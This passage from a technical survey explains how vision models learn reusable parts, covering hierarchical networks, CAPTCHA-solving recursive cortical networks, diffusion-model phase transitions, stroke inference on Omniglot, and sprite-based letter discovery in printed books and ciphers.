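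| After moving the pixels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The convolutions are deterministic, so all the variation within a template comes from the pooling layers and the noise. The two patches can shift in 3 × 3 = 9 ways and the five pixels in 3⁵ = 243 ways, which gives 2,187 combinations from one template, although some produce the same strip. Without pooling, the network would need a separate template for each arrangement.

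The network learns the features by repeatedly passing messages up from the image to the categories and back down. At a pool with M possible positions, the upward message is the strongest evidence at any position minus log M. A 3 by 3 window has nine positions, so the penalty is log 9, or about 2.2, wherever in the window the feature appears.

Taking the strongest response in a neighbourhood is also a standard step in convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image to classify it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that one upward pass through their trained network performs the same calculation as a convolutional network with binary weights and pooling as the only nonlinearity. The two networks learn their weights differently. A convolutional classifier's weights only have to separate the categories, while the hierarchical network's weights also have to generate the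 images.

### Squares, circles and digits

For their first test, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated images that each contained a square or a circle, crossed by a forward or a backward diagonal line. They shifted the shapes, the lines and then the individual pixels within 3 by 3 windows, and flipped one pixel in a thousand.

Given 100 of these images without labels, the network recovered the shapes and lines in its lower layer and the four combinations in its upper layer, almost perfectly in every run. Learning took 7 minutes on one processor. The researchers then used the four templates to sort 10,000 new images, and only 60 went into the wrong group. The network could also fill in missing pixels.

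They had set the network's architecture, noise level and feature density to match the process that generated the images. The test therefore shows that message passing can fill in a hierarchy when its outline is known, but not that the network could infer the number of layers or features.

The researchers trained the network again with labels that divided the four combinations into two categories, so that neither the shape nor the line alone determined the category. The network learned the same features as before and grouped the templates correctly, with an error of 0.07%. A convolutional network of the same form had an error of 0.5%, and a more standard one 2.5%, even though the researchers tuned both on the test images.

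The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues trained the network on only 40 digits per class, this time with labels. Sixteen fixed filters first converted each digit into edge responses. The network had 64 lower features and 32 templates per class. For comparison, the researchers trained convolutional networks on the same digits and kept the one with the lowest error on clean test digits. Neither model was trained on corrupted digits.

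| Test digits | Convolutional network: error | Hierarchical network: error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.53% | 11.15% |
| Noise | 39.28% | 20.69% |
| Line clutter | 55.77% | 37.22% |
| Grid | 82.69% | 68.52% |
| Deletion | 25.05% | 22.03% |
| Patches | 16.27% | 14.52% |
| Border | 17.78% | 16.97% |

The hierarchical network did slightly worse on clean digits but better on every kind of corruption, and much better on noise, line clutter and grids. Part of the reason is that, in a single upward pass, changing the assumed noise level rescales all the evidence without changing its order, so the network chooses the same category. It can therefore learn from clean digits, where parts are easier to find, and classify noisy ones without retraining.

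The lower features were fragments of digits, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues describe as reusable parts based on pictures of the features, not a measurement of reuse. The reuse is also narrower than in the page of text. Each feature could be up to 26 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image, which leaves 3 × 3 positions. A short stroke learned at the top of a digit could not be reused at the bottom, so a part was reusable mainly because many templates could include it. The upper layer had 32 templates per class for 40 training digits, enough to store most of those digits almost individually. It was more than a plain list of examples because its 320 templates shared 64 lower features.

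Training on 400 digits took about 17 hours on one processor and up to 150 gigabytes of memory. Time and memory both grow in proportion to the number of images, so the full MNIST training set of 60,000 would need more than 100 days and over 22,000 gigabytes. Learning from small groups of images, as the single-layer network can, would avoid the memory problem.

### Objects in photographs

Learning an object's parts from photographs requires separating the object from the background, which in turn requires some idea of what the object looks like. Kortylewski, Wieczorek and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Greedy Structure Learning of Hierarchical Compositional Models* by learning a model of the background at the same time. They gave the program the class of each training image, such as "watch" or "bike", but no object outlines, and did not specify how many parts or layers to use.

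The smallest pieces in their model are Gabor filters, short striped patterns that each match an edge at one angle. An image is a weighted sum of these filters plus a residual, so the composition rule is addition. The program learns parts one at a time:

1. It makes two rough part models from random patches of the images. One of them stays fixed and represents the background.
2. It finds the places where the other model fits better than the background does, cuts out those patches, and relearns the part from them.
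3. After five rounds it fixes the part and starts a new one, mostly using regions that the existing parts explain poorly.
4. It stops when a new part explains nothing better than the old parts or the background.

The program then builds the next layer from these parts, and keeps adding layers until another one no longer makes the model more probable. Finally, it lines up all the images by their largest part and assembles a model of the whole object, adding large parts first and small ones last.

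In the model of a bike, both wheels used the same stored part. This reuse within a single object also helps learning, because each photograph provides two examples of a wheel. The method learned the parts of windmills but could not assemble them, because it assumes that the angles between parts stay roughly the same, and a windmill's sails turn.

Kortylewski and colleagues used the learned parts as inputs to a classifier for ten kinds of object. They trained it on images from one source, such as Amazon's shop, and tested it on images from another. They compared the results with those of an earlier method that used the same filters, but whose number of layers (two) and number of parts people had set in advance. When trained on Amazon images and tested on a general collection called Caltech256, the new method classified 54.0% of images correctly, compared with 41.2% for the earlier one. When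 trained on images from a high-resolution camera and tested on webcam images, the new method did slightly worse than the earlier one, with 65.6% against 68.2%. Kortylewski and colleagues attribute this to the varied viewpoints in the camera images, since their method learns only one model per object.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that a learned hierarchy is more useful than one set by hand. Judging whether the parts are also more meaningful requires looking at them, and the researchers show only a few pictures of them.

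### Letters in distorted text

The best-known hierarchical part model is the recursive cortical network. In *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, George, Lehrach and colleagues (2017) used it to solve CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles, often made of distorted and crowded letters, that websites use to block automated programs.

Like the hierarchical compositional network, the recursive cortical network alternates layers of features with pooling layers. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a square, which consists of four corners, each made of short line segments. The paper also describes adding lateral connections between neighbouring pools and modelling surfaces separately from contours. Colours change gradually across a surface except where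 a contour interrupts them. Separating surfaces from contours lets the network recognise a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour.

The lateral connections correct a weakness in simple pooling, which lets the pieces of a contour drift apart. If two strokes meet at a corner and each moves independently within a 3 by 3 window, they still meet exactly in only 9 of the 81 combinations. For a chain of five strokes, all four joins stay intact in only one case out of 6,561. A larger window lets the model recognise more distorted letters, but it also lets the pieces drift further apart. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, explain that lateral connections make the position of each piece depend on its neighbours, which keeps contours continuous. The network keeps separate connections for each larger feature, so the same line segment can join its neighbours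 one way in an "S" and another way in an "A".

Reading crowded letters also requires explaining away. In the 2020 paper's example, a few strokes look like an "m" on their own, but the rest of the picture makes "un" a better reading. The upward pass proposes both readings, and the downward pass makes them compete for the same strokes.

The network was trained on clean, labeled characters. For Google's reCAPTCHA, it used five examples per character from the Georgia font, according to the news report *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*. It solved 66.6% of the reCAPTCHA puzzles, while people solve about 87%. It also solved 64.4% of BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A 1% success rate is enough to make a CAPTCHA ineffective. A competing neural network reached 89.9%, but it needed 2.3 million training images, and its accuracy fell sharply when the letters were slightly further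 apart.

So the researchers gave the recursive cortical network the alphabet, whereas the single-layer network had to discover it from a page. The recursive cortical network learned the level below letters, the contours and corners that make them up. It also relied on a lot of built-in structure, which its developers at the company Vicarious call "scaffolding". Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) lists the separation of contours from surfaces, and of objects from their background, as assumptions that most neural networks do not make. The small number of training examples is impressive, but it is due to these assumptions as well as to the use of parts.

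### The Random Hierarchy Model

Researchers designed all of these systems as hierarchies. An ordinary diffusion model has no explicit parts or levels, since it only learns to remove noise. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) nevertheless reports signs of a hierarchy in the images such a model produces.

The researchers first used artificial data with a known hierarchy, generated by the Random Hierarchy Model, to work out what to expect. The model works like a grammar, in which a class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of these expands into another string, and so on down to the bottom level, which represents the pixels. Every symbol has several possible expansions, which the researchers choose at random in advance. No two symbols share an expansion, so a complete, clean datum always determines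 its class.

In one of their examples, each of 32 symbols has 8 expansions into pairs. After 10 levels, a datum contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 symbols. Only 32 × 8 = 256 of the 32² = 1,024 possible pairs are legal at each level, a fraction f = 0.25. The illegal pairs make it possible to correct errors. If noise obscures one symbol, many of the candidates for it can be ruled out because they would form an illegal pair with its neighbour, and the levels above exclude more.

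Suppose that the noisy datum gives each bottom symbol's true value a probability p. Averaged over the random choice of rules, the probability for the true symbol one level up is

p′ = [pˢ + f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1) · (1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f · (1 − pˢ)]

where v is the number of symbols, m the number of expansions per symbol, and s the length of each expansion. Applying the formula ten times, with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, gives the probability of the correct class:

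| Level | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom symbols | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 levels up | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 levels up | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Class, 10 levels up | 0.99 | 0.03 |

When noise is below about p = 0.29, each level corrects some of the errors from the level below, and the class is almost certain. Above that, errors accumulate until the probability of the correct class is 1 in 32, no better than chance. The change becomes sharper as the hierarchy gets taller, which is why Sclocchi and colleagues call it a phase transition. The transition occurs only if s × f is below 1. Otherwise, too many strings are legal for the levels to correct errors, and in a tall hierarchy even slight noise destroys the information about the class.

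The bottom symbols have no such threshold, and the chance of recovering each one falls gradually as the noise increases. Just beyond the transition, a program that removes the noise will usually produce a datum from a different class. But many of the original symbols can reappear in it, because the noisy datum still contains some evidence about individual symbols and all classes draw on the same 32.

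### Photographs that change class

Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They added noise to a photograph for up to 1,000 steps, then used a trained diffusion model to remove it. They gave the model no information about the photograph's class.

With little noise, a leopard stayed a leopard and only details such as its eyes changed. With more noise, the animal became a wolf whose eyes, nose and ears resembled the leopard's. With still more, it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car turned into a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

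To measure the effect, they fed the original and regenerated images to ConvNeXt, a network trained to classify photographs, and compared its responses layer by layer. Its early layers respond to small features, and its output gives the class. Across 10,000 photographs, the similarity of the outputs dropped sharply after about half of the 1,000 noise steps, while the similarity in the early layers fell gradually. After the drop, responses were most similar in the early layers, as the theory predicts. Another family of classifiers gave the same pattern. These results contradict earlier reports that heavy noise preserves only the large-scale features of an image.

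A sudden change of class would not be enough to show a hierarchy, because it also happens in much simpler data, where each class is a single cluster of points. Sclocchi and colleagues show that such data does not reproduce the survival of low-level features when an image changes class. This survival is therefore more informative, and it suggests that photographs of different things share small features, which larger features combine.

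This is evidence about how photographs are organised, but it doesn't provide a set of parts that a person could read. The diffusion model has no list with an entry for "ear", and a similarity score for a whole layer of ConvNeXt doesn't identify which features survived. The levels are also a substitute for the real ones, because they come from a classifier that learned from labels. The calculation assumes a program that already knows all the rules of the grammar, while a diffusion model has to learn from examples.

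### Follow-up studies

Favero (2025) finds, in the thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, that the number of examples a diffusion model needs to learn such a grammar grows only as a power of the size of the data, whereas learning data with no structure would take exponentially many. Favero also reports the transition in text, which suggests that it is not specific to images.

*Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) applied the procedure 100 times in a row, starting from ImageNet photographs. With little noise at each step, activations in the later layers of ConvNeXt stayed similar to those for the original photograph for longer than activations in the early layers. With more noise, all the layers lost similarity faster and their order changed, in keeping with the 2024 result. The quantitative test used only 20 photographs.

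In the original Random Hierarchy Model, all valid data are equally likely, so no example is more typical than another. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) makes some rules more common than others to study which training examples diffusion models memorise. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) measures the noise levels at which class labels, object outlines and edges emerge in real images. These levels depend on whether the diffusion model works on pixels or on codes from another network, and on how that other network was trained. The order in which features emerge therefore depends partly on how the model represents images, so it doesn't directly show how the images are built.

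A hierarchy in a diffusion model can group whole images rather than parts. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) compares the groupings implicit in a diffusion model with those of Cobweb, a program that sorts examples into an explicit tree of concepts. On handwritten digits, both merged the 2s with the 8s, and on pictures of clothing, both merged similar kinds of item. These hierarchies group images by resemblance, so a 2 and an 8 can share a branch even if the model has no stored curve that it uses to draw both.

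## Pen strokes in handwritten characters

The digit fragments that the hierarchical network learned from MNIST looked plausible, but MNIST contains only finished images, so nobody can compare the fragments with the strokes people made. Omniglot, another handwriting dataset, allows this comparison because it includes recordings of the pen's movements.

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) describe building the Omniglot dataset from 1,623 printed characters in 50 alphabets, taken from a website about writing systems. Some of the alphabets are in everyday use, such as Greek and Hebrew, and others come from television shows and video games. Online workers copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and 20 people drew each one. The recordings track the pen's position over time, so they show where each stroke begins,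 which way it goes and when the pen lifts. The characters were often new to the people copying them, so practised writers of a script might use different strokes.

### Sub-strokes, strokes and relations

Lake and colleagues' model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it. A stroke is everything drawn between putting the pen down and lifting it. Strokes consist of sub-strokes, which are movements between brief pauses of the pen. Each sub-stroke is a smooth curve with five control points and a size. A relation specifies where a stroke starts. In the fitted model, half of all strokes start somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the beginning of one, and 34% independently of the others.

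The model also has a library of standard movements. To make it, the researchers cut the recordings for 30 of the alphabets wherever the pen paused. This gave about 55,000 sub-strokes, which they grouped by shape and size into 1,250 types. The same type can appear in many characters, and several times in one character.

The program invents a new character like this:

1. It picks the number of strokes, and then the number of sub-strokes in each, using the frequencies in the recordings.
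2. It picks a movement from the library for the first sub-stroke of each stroke. The probability of each later movement depends on the one before it.
3. It picks exact control points and a size for every movement.
4. It picks a relation for each stroke.

If κ is the number of strokes, Sᵢ the i-th stroke and Rᵢ its relation to the earlier ones, the probability of the character is

P(κ) · P(S₁) P(R₁) · P(S₂) P(R₂ | S₁) · … · P(S_κ) P(R_κ | S₁, …, S_κ₋₁)

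To draw an example of the character, the program shifts the control points slightly, as an unsteady hand would, and rescales the whole drawing a little. It then lays ink along the path and adds some blur and noise. A "T" could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical stroke that starts halfway along it. If the horizontal stroke comes out too high in one example, the vertical stroke moves up with it.

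The program adds up the ink from all the strokes and caps it at 1, so the composition rule is a logical OR that allows shades of grey. The parts can vary more than the binary patches of the single-layer network, because a library entry specifies a range of likely curves instead of a fixed shape.

### Finding the strokes in an image

BPL infers a program that could have drawn a new character from the character's image alone. It first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide. A simulated pen then moves randomly along these lines until it has covered all of them. At a junction, it takes a path that turns by θ degrees with probability proportional to exp(−λθ), so it tends to go straight. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as 90.

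In one of the researchers' examples, the pen can follow paths that turn by 0, 28 and 47 degrees. With λ = 0.05, it goes straight 69% of the time, takes the 28-degree path 17% of the time and the 47-degree path 7% of the time, lifts 7% of the time, and turns back less than 1% of the time. The program varies λ and collects up to 150 candidate sets of strokes. It divides the strokes into sub-strokes, uses the library to score the candidates, and adjusts the curves of the best ones to fit the original pixels.

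An image of a character contains little information about the order and direction of its strokes. Two strokes can be drawn in 2 × 2² = 8 ways that produce the same image, and five strokes in 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 ways. For characters with up to five strokes, BPL tries every combination of order and direction and keeps the most probable one. The choice therefore depends on drawing habits it learned from the recordings, such as starting near the top left. In an experiment that removed what the model had learned about typical strokes and their positions, many different ways of drawing a plus sign had equal prior probability.

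### Comparisons with people

In one-shot classification, a person or model sees a single image of a new character and must find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. BPL does this by checking how well the program for one image can redraw the other. The table includes later results collected in *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a review of the first three years of work on the data set.

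| | Used pen recordings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.5% |
| BPL | Yes | 3.3% |
| Recursive cortical network | No | 7.3% |
| Convolutional network | No | 13.5% |
| Prototypical network | No | 13.7% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | No | 1.5% |

People might have done better with more time or a reward for accuracy. A prototypical network learns a code in which images of the same character lie close together, and the attentive recurrent comparator repeatedly compares regions of two images. The comparator had the lowest error, but its designers rotated the original characters to give it four times as many kinds to train on, and also trained it on distorted copies of the images. It does not represent characters as strokes, so accurate classification is poor evidence that a model has found strokes.

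A second test is more relevant to strokes. Lake and colleagues showed judges nine drawings of a character by people and nine by BPL, and asked which set came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When BPL had to draw each character as one continuous curve, the judges were right 65% of the time.

Finished drawings show almost nothing about stroke order, so the researchers also had judges watch films of a person and BPL drawing the same character. The judges correctly identified BPL 59% of the time, and 71% when the researchers randomised its stroke order and direction. BPL's movements were therefore fairly humanlike but still distinguishable from a person's.

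BPL learned its library of strokes from recorded pen movements, and its designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, so these results don't show that a program can discover strokes from pixels. Given that knowledge, BPL can find the strokes of a new character from pixels alone. It needs surprisingly few recordings. When it was trained on five alphabets instead of 30, its error rose only to 4.3% for one set of alphabets and 4.0% for another, while the prototypical network's rose to about 30%. Much of this performance comes from the built-in structure, which Lake and colleagues describe as "prewired".

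### Neural networks trained on pen movements

BPL generates the strokes of a new character almost independently of one another, so its characters tend to be simpler than real ones. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) replaces BPL's library and relations with neural networks. The model draws one stroke at a time on a canvas. One network takes the canvas as input and generates the stroke's starting point, another generates its path, and a third determines whether to stop. After each stroke, an ordinary drawing program adds the ink to the canvas, so the next stroke can depend on everything drawn so far.

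This helped the model generate more realistic characters, but its one-shot classification error was 5.7%, slightly worse than BPL's. It also joined strokes less neatly, because it no longer had explicit rules for where they should meet.

Feinman and Lake compared the model's strokes with people's by eye, using 27 images of three characters. For a character that everyone had drawn the same way, the model found the same division into strokes in all nine images, whereas BPL divided two of them in unlikely ways. For a more complicated character that people had drawn in several ways, the model's divisions also varied, but BPL's were the same every time. These results are encouraging, but three characters are too few to show how often the model is right.

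The model learned all of this from the recordings, so it is no closer than BPL to discovering strokes from images. It reuses a procedure for drawing strokes rather than a stored list of them. This is a weaker form of reuse than storing one "e" and using it for a whole page.

### Learning to draw from images alone

Gokceoglu and Akbas (2022), in *Character Generation Through Self-Supervised Vectorization*, trained a drawing program without any recordings of pen strokes. The program receives an image of a character and repeatedly chooses a stroke, which a separate renderer turns into pixels. It is rewarded for strokes that match the ink in the image and penalized for each additional stroke. After every stroke, it removes the matching ink from the image so that later strokes aren't rewarded for covering the same pixels, which is a simple form of explaining away.

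The researchers trained the program on the 30 background alphabets and tested it on the other 20. On average over these 20 alphabets, it used about 7.7 strokes per character, compared with 2.8 for people. The difference was largest for Sylheti, a South Asian script, where the program used 11.4 strokes and people used 2.8. The program used fewer strokes than people only for Angelic, an alphabet of occult writing, with 3.9 against 4.5.

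Part of the reason is that each stroke is a quadratic Bézier curve, which has a start, an end and one control point. Such a curve can't reverse its bend, so an "S" needs at least two strokes. But dividing people's strokes at every pause would probably not close the gap. Lake and colleagues got 55,000 sub-strokes from 19,280 drawings, or fewer than three per drawing, although they left out the very short ones.

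Gokceoglu and Akbas measured how closely the finished images matched the originals, but did not compare the order or shape of the strokes with the recordings. The image error was about twice that of two earlier drawing programs. The general structure of the characters survived, but some small details did not. Because order and shape were not compared, the only evidence on whether the strokes agree with human ones is their number, which is usually far too high.

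The renderer draws every part as a smooth line and, for Omniglot, gives all lines the same width. The program therefore could not have learned a solid patch or half of a letter as a part, whatever the images contained. It only had to learn which curves to draw and where.

In *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (2022), Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues measured how much this kind of help matters. They presented DooD, a model that also learns from images alone. Its recognition network takes the ink not yet accounted for, chooses a region, and fits a curve there, repeating this for up to six strokes. After training only on MNIST digits, DooD could redraw Omniglot characters and simple sketches almost perfectly.

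When Liang and colleagues replaced the renderer with a neural network that had to learn to draw strokes, the results were blurry and some strokes were missing. One Omniglot character came out as a 9. When they instead stopped giving the model what it had already drawn, it always used all six strokes. A recognition network can therefore explain away ink that earlier strokes account for, if it works in several steps and receives the remaining ink at each step.

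The researchers also sorted DooD's strokes into eight groups by similarity. Some groups had shapes that a person could name, such as a "c", a mirrored "c" and a looped "ℓ". In an earlier model without a stroke renderer, some groups contained whole characters such as "0". On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, DooD scored 0.21 and the earlier model 0.11. DooD's strokes form recognisable types, but only loosely. The researchers did not compare them with the strokes that people drew.

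### Recent work on strokes and drawing programs

By 2026, researchers could train a general-purpose vision and language model to find strokes. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Stroke-Level Structural Analysis of Hieroglyphic Scripts without Language-Specific Priors*, did this with a system called HieroSA. It describes a character as a list of straight line segments, and it learned from images of Chinese characters, Japanese kanji or oracle bone script, an ancient form of Chinese writing. The main reward during training is

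(share of the ink covered) × (1 − 0.1 × number of invalid strokes)

A stroke is invalid if it goes outside the ink or covers too little new ink. Covering 80% of the ink with two invalid strokes gives a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The researchers then tested the system on Chinese characters for which people had marked the true strokes. The last three columns give the average errors in the number of strokes, the position of their centres and their length. Positions and lengths are measured relative to the image.

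| System | Ink covered | Number | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HieroSA, trained on Chinese | 68.2% | 5.5 | 0.069 | 0.175 |
| HieroSA, trained on Japanese | 57.5% | 4.3 | 0.070 | 0.166 |
| HieroSA, trained on oracle bones | 55.1% | 10.7 | 0.077 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 9.5 | 0.560 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 11.4 | 0.705 | 0.303 |

HieroSA places strokes well but often produces the wrong number of them. The version trained on Chinese covered the most ink, but the version trained on Japanese came closer to the true number and length of strokes, so a model that redraws more of an image does not necessarily come closer to the strokes people use.

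GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are general models from 2025 that were not trained for this task, so their scores are a poor guide to what models from late 2026 can do. The scoring is also strict, because a stroke gets no credit if any point on it falls outside the ink.

The number of strokes also depends on the penalty for invalid ones. In short training runs, HieroSA used an average of 26.6 strokes without the penalty and 4.8 with the usual penalty. Luo and colleagues accept that HieroSA's strokes may differ from the conventional ones. They see this as an advantage for scripts such as oracle bone writing, for which they know of no standard division into strokes.

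Systems that recover the order of strokes still learn from pen recordings. In *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery with Diffusion Models*, Nagamatsu, Toyota and Uchida (2026) trained a diffusion model to turn an image of a Chinese character into a pen path. The model learned general tendencies in stroke order, which carried over to some extent to Latin letters. The method in *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery via Autoregressive Ordered Stroke Instance Prediction* (2026) first finds the strokes in order, then the movement within each.

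A program can redraw a letter without using strokes. *VecGlypher* (2026) trains a language model to write drawing code for letters in the style of a few examples. The code traces the outline of each letter, so an "O", which a person would draw with a single stroke, would be two closed curves, one around the outside of the ink and one around the hole.

Classification on Omniglot has become routine. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports very high accuracy and describes the data set as relatively simple compared with photographs. The latest exact scores it found for comparison were from 2018 and 2022. Many classification studies use an easier test with characters from different alphabets. The prototypical network's error was 4.0% on a test of this kind and 13.7% on the original test. The 2019 review found much less progress on Omniglot's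 other four tasks, which are dividing a character into strokes, drawing new examples of a character, inventing characters that fit a given alphabet, and inventing characters without a given alphabet.

### Strokes that nobody drew

A stroke in a redrawn character passes the switching test, so it is causal within the model. It is less clear whether the stroke is causally meaningful in the stronger sense if nobody drew the character that way.

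One reason to call removing a stroke meaningful is that a person could leave out the same stroke when drawing the character, and the result would have the gap that the model predicts. The recordings also show that people draw the same character in different ways. The Omniglot workers were copying printed shapes, so their 20 drawings of a character mainly share its shape, and each person's strokes were one way to reproduce it. A model that finds another way has arguably done the same task.

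By contrast, Feinman and Lake argue in *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) that a model trained without recordings may not reflect how people produce characters. This matters most when the model has to predict new drawings. Suppose people draw an "L" in one stroke and a model uses two, each with its own random error of about 2 pixels in every direction. The gap between the two strokes will then vary by about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 pixels, so many of the model's new examples will have a gap at the corner that human examples lack, because people draw the letter without lifting the pen.

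The tests with judges support this objection. When BPL was forced to draw each character as one curve, judges could more easily tell its finished drawings from human ones, so a wrong division into strokes can have visible effects. Many examples of the same character could therefore help a model find the right division without recordings. By this standard, using 7.7 strokes where people use 2.8 is an error, even if the redrawn image is correct.

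The order and direction of strokes leave almost no trace in uniform black ink. A model with the right strokes in the wrong order would be wrong about how the hand moved, but it could predict finished drawings as well as a model with the right order. Opaque paint would provide more evidence. *Pictura* (2026) generates colour pictures from 256 strokes, each of which covers the strokes beneath it, so where two strokes of different colours cross, a viewer can see which came later.

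## Characters in printed books and manuscripts

A printed page has a clearer set of parts than a handwritten character, because the printer set nearly every letter from its own piece of type. Researchers can also check the learned letters against a transcription, although it does not record where each letter sits on the page. In *The Learnable Typewriter*, Ioannis Siglidis and colleagues tested letter discovery on lines of real text, both with and without transcriptions. They trained a separate model for each collection of similar documents.

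Their model adapts a design that researchers had developed for scenes with several objects. It stores K sprites, which are small grey images that it can paste into any line, and redraws a line like this:

1. An encoder network turns the line into a row of feature vectors, one for every 16 pixels of width.
2. At each position, the model gives every sprite a probability and blends the sprites in those proportions.
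3. A second network sets the size, exact position and colour of the blend.
4. The model layers the results over a plain background, whose colour it also predicts.

Without transcriptions, training only reduces the squared difference between the redrawn line and the original. A sprite earns nothing for being a whole letter.

### Letters from images alone

The researchers used three collections. The first was a printed volume from Google1000, a set of scanned books, with 83 different characters. The second was the Copiale cipher, an encrypted manuscript by an 18th-century German secret society, with 112 characters. The third was 14 charters from Fontenay Abbey, written in the 12th and early 13th centuries, with 163 lines and 47 characters. They judged the charters too difficult for the version without transcriptions, so the comparison covers only the book and the cipher.

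*The Learnable Typewriter* reports the character error rate, which is the number of characters one has to substitute, delete or insert to correct the program's reading, divided by the length of the true text. To compute this, a program aligned the sequences of sprites with transcribed lines and gave each sprite the character that fitted best. It also discarded sprites if this lowered the error on the training lines, since some sprites only touched up the picture and did not stand for any character. So even the "unsupervised" error rates depend on transcriptions, although these had no influence on the sprites themselves. In practice, a user could assign the characters by looking at the sprites.

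| Document and method | Transcriptions in training | Reconstruction error (thousandths) | Character error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book, DTI-Sprites | No | 2.54 | 18.4% |
| Printed book, Learnable Typewriter | No | 7.1 | 7.7% |
| Printed book, Learnable Typewriter | Yes | 3.5 | 0.85% |
| Copiale cipher, Learnable Typewriter | No | 19.3 | 52.6% |
| Copiale cipher, Learnable Typewriter | Yes | 18.1 | 4.2% |

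An error of 7.7% on print is good for a model that starts without an alphabet. FontAdaptor, which receives one example of each character, had an error of 6.7%. But the reference text for the book came from another text-recognition program, so small differences in error mean little.

Siglidis and colleagues adapted DTI-Sprites, an older sprite model, to lines of text. It reconstructed the book more accurately than either version of the Learnable Typewriter but transcribed it much less accurately. Many of its sprites were duplicates of common letters. MarioNette, another sprite model, produced letter-like shapes but did not separate them cleanly from the background.

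The Learnable Typewriter made several kinds of mistakes. In the printed book, it often drew an "m" by joining the "n" sprite to the "m" sprite. If it does this in the word "time", the picture may be excellent, but its transcription is "tinme", one error in four characters. It also learned several sprites for "e", the most common letter. In the cipher, it learned several for the most common character, which resembles a "c", and many of its other sprites were general-purpose strokes that it combined to draw different characters. In both documents, some of the least used sprites never developed into characters.

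Common letters get extra sprites because training minimizes the total pixel error. Suppose "e" occurs 1,000 times and "Z" twice. A second "e" sprite that corrects two pixels in half of the copies removes 1,000 pixel errors, while a perfect "Z" sprite might remove 300. The model therefore reaches a lower total error by refining "e" and drawing "Z" badly.

The error rate also depended on the number of sprites. The 7.7% result used 60 sprites for 83 characters, so at least 23 characters, presumably rare ones, could never be read correctly. The error was 15.0% with 30 sprites, 6.9% with 120, and 5.7% with 240. Spare sprites helped much less here than they did with the small binary images.

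The error on the cipher fell from 52.6% to 29.9% when the researchers let common pairs and triples of sprites stand for characters. This suggests that much of the original error came from how the model divided up the characters, not from drawing them badly. Many of the reusable pieces it found were smaller than the characters a reader would recognise, and were more like the strokes in the previous section than the letters of an alphabet.

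### How transcriptions enter the training

In the version with transcriptions, Siglidis and colleagues assigned one sprite to each character before training. In addition to the reconstruction error, they used a second penalty that is low when the chosen sprites spell out the transcription. This is weak supervision, because the transcription gives the characters in order but not their positions or shapes.

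A line has more positions than characters, so they used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced for problems such as speech recognition. CTC adds a blank label for positions where no character is read. To turn a sequence of labels into text, one merges neighbouring copies of the same label and then removes the blanks. A double letter therefore needs a blank between its two copies.

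Suppose that a line has three positions and the transcription is "no". The network gives these probabilities:

| Position | n | o | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Writing the blank as a dash, five sequences produce "no":

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| n n o | 0.168 |
| n o o | 0.168 |
| n o – | 0.021 |
| n – o | 0.224 |
| – n o | 0.048 |

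These sequences have a total probability of 0.629, so the CTC loss is −log 0.629, or about 0.46. Training can reduce the loss by making any of these sequences more probable, so nobody has to mark where the "n" ends. A real line has far too many sequences to list, but Graves and colleagues gave an efficient way to add up their probabilities from left to right.

With this extra loss, nearly every sprite for the printed book became a recognisable character, except for very rare ones such as the capital "Z". The reconstruction error also halved. This suggests that the model without transcriptions had reached a poor solution even in terms of reconstruction error, although the model with transcriptions also had more sprites.

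The results on the cipher are stronger evidence that the problem is ambiguity. Adding transcriptions reduced the character error from 52.6% to 4.2% but changed the reconstruction error by only about 6%. Two sets of sprites can therefore redraw a manuscript almost equally well even though only one of them consists of characters, and a better search for the lowest reconstruction error would not reliably find that set. Siglidis and colleagues call this a core limitation of existing unsupervised methods and say it is why they use transcriptions.

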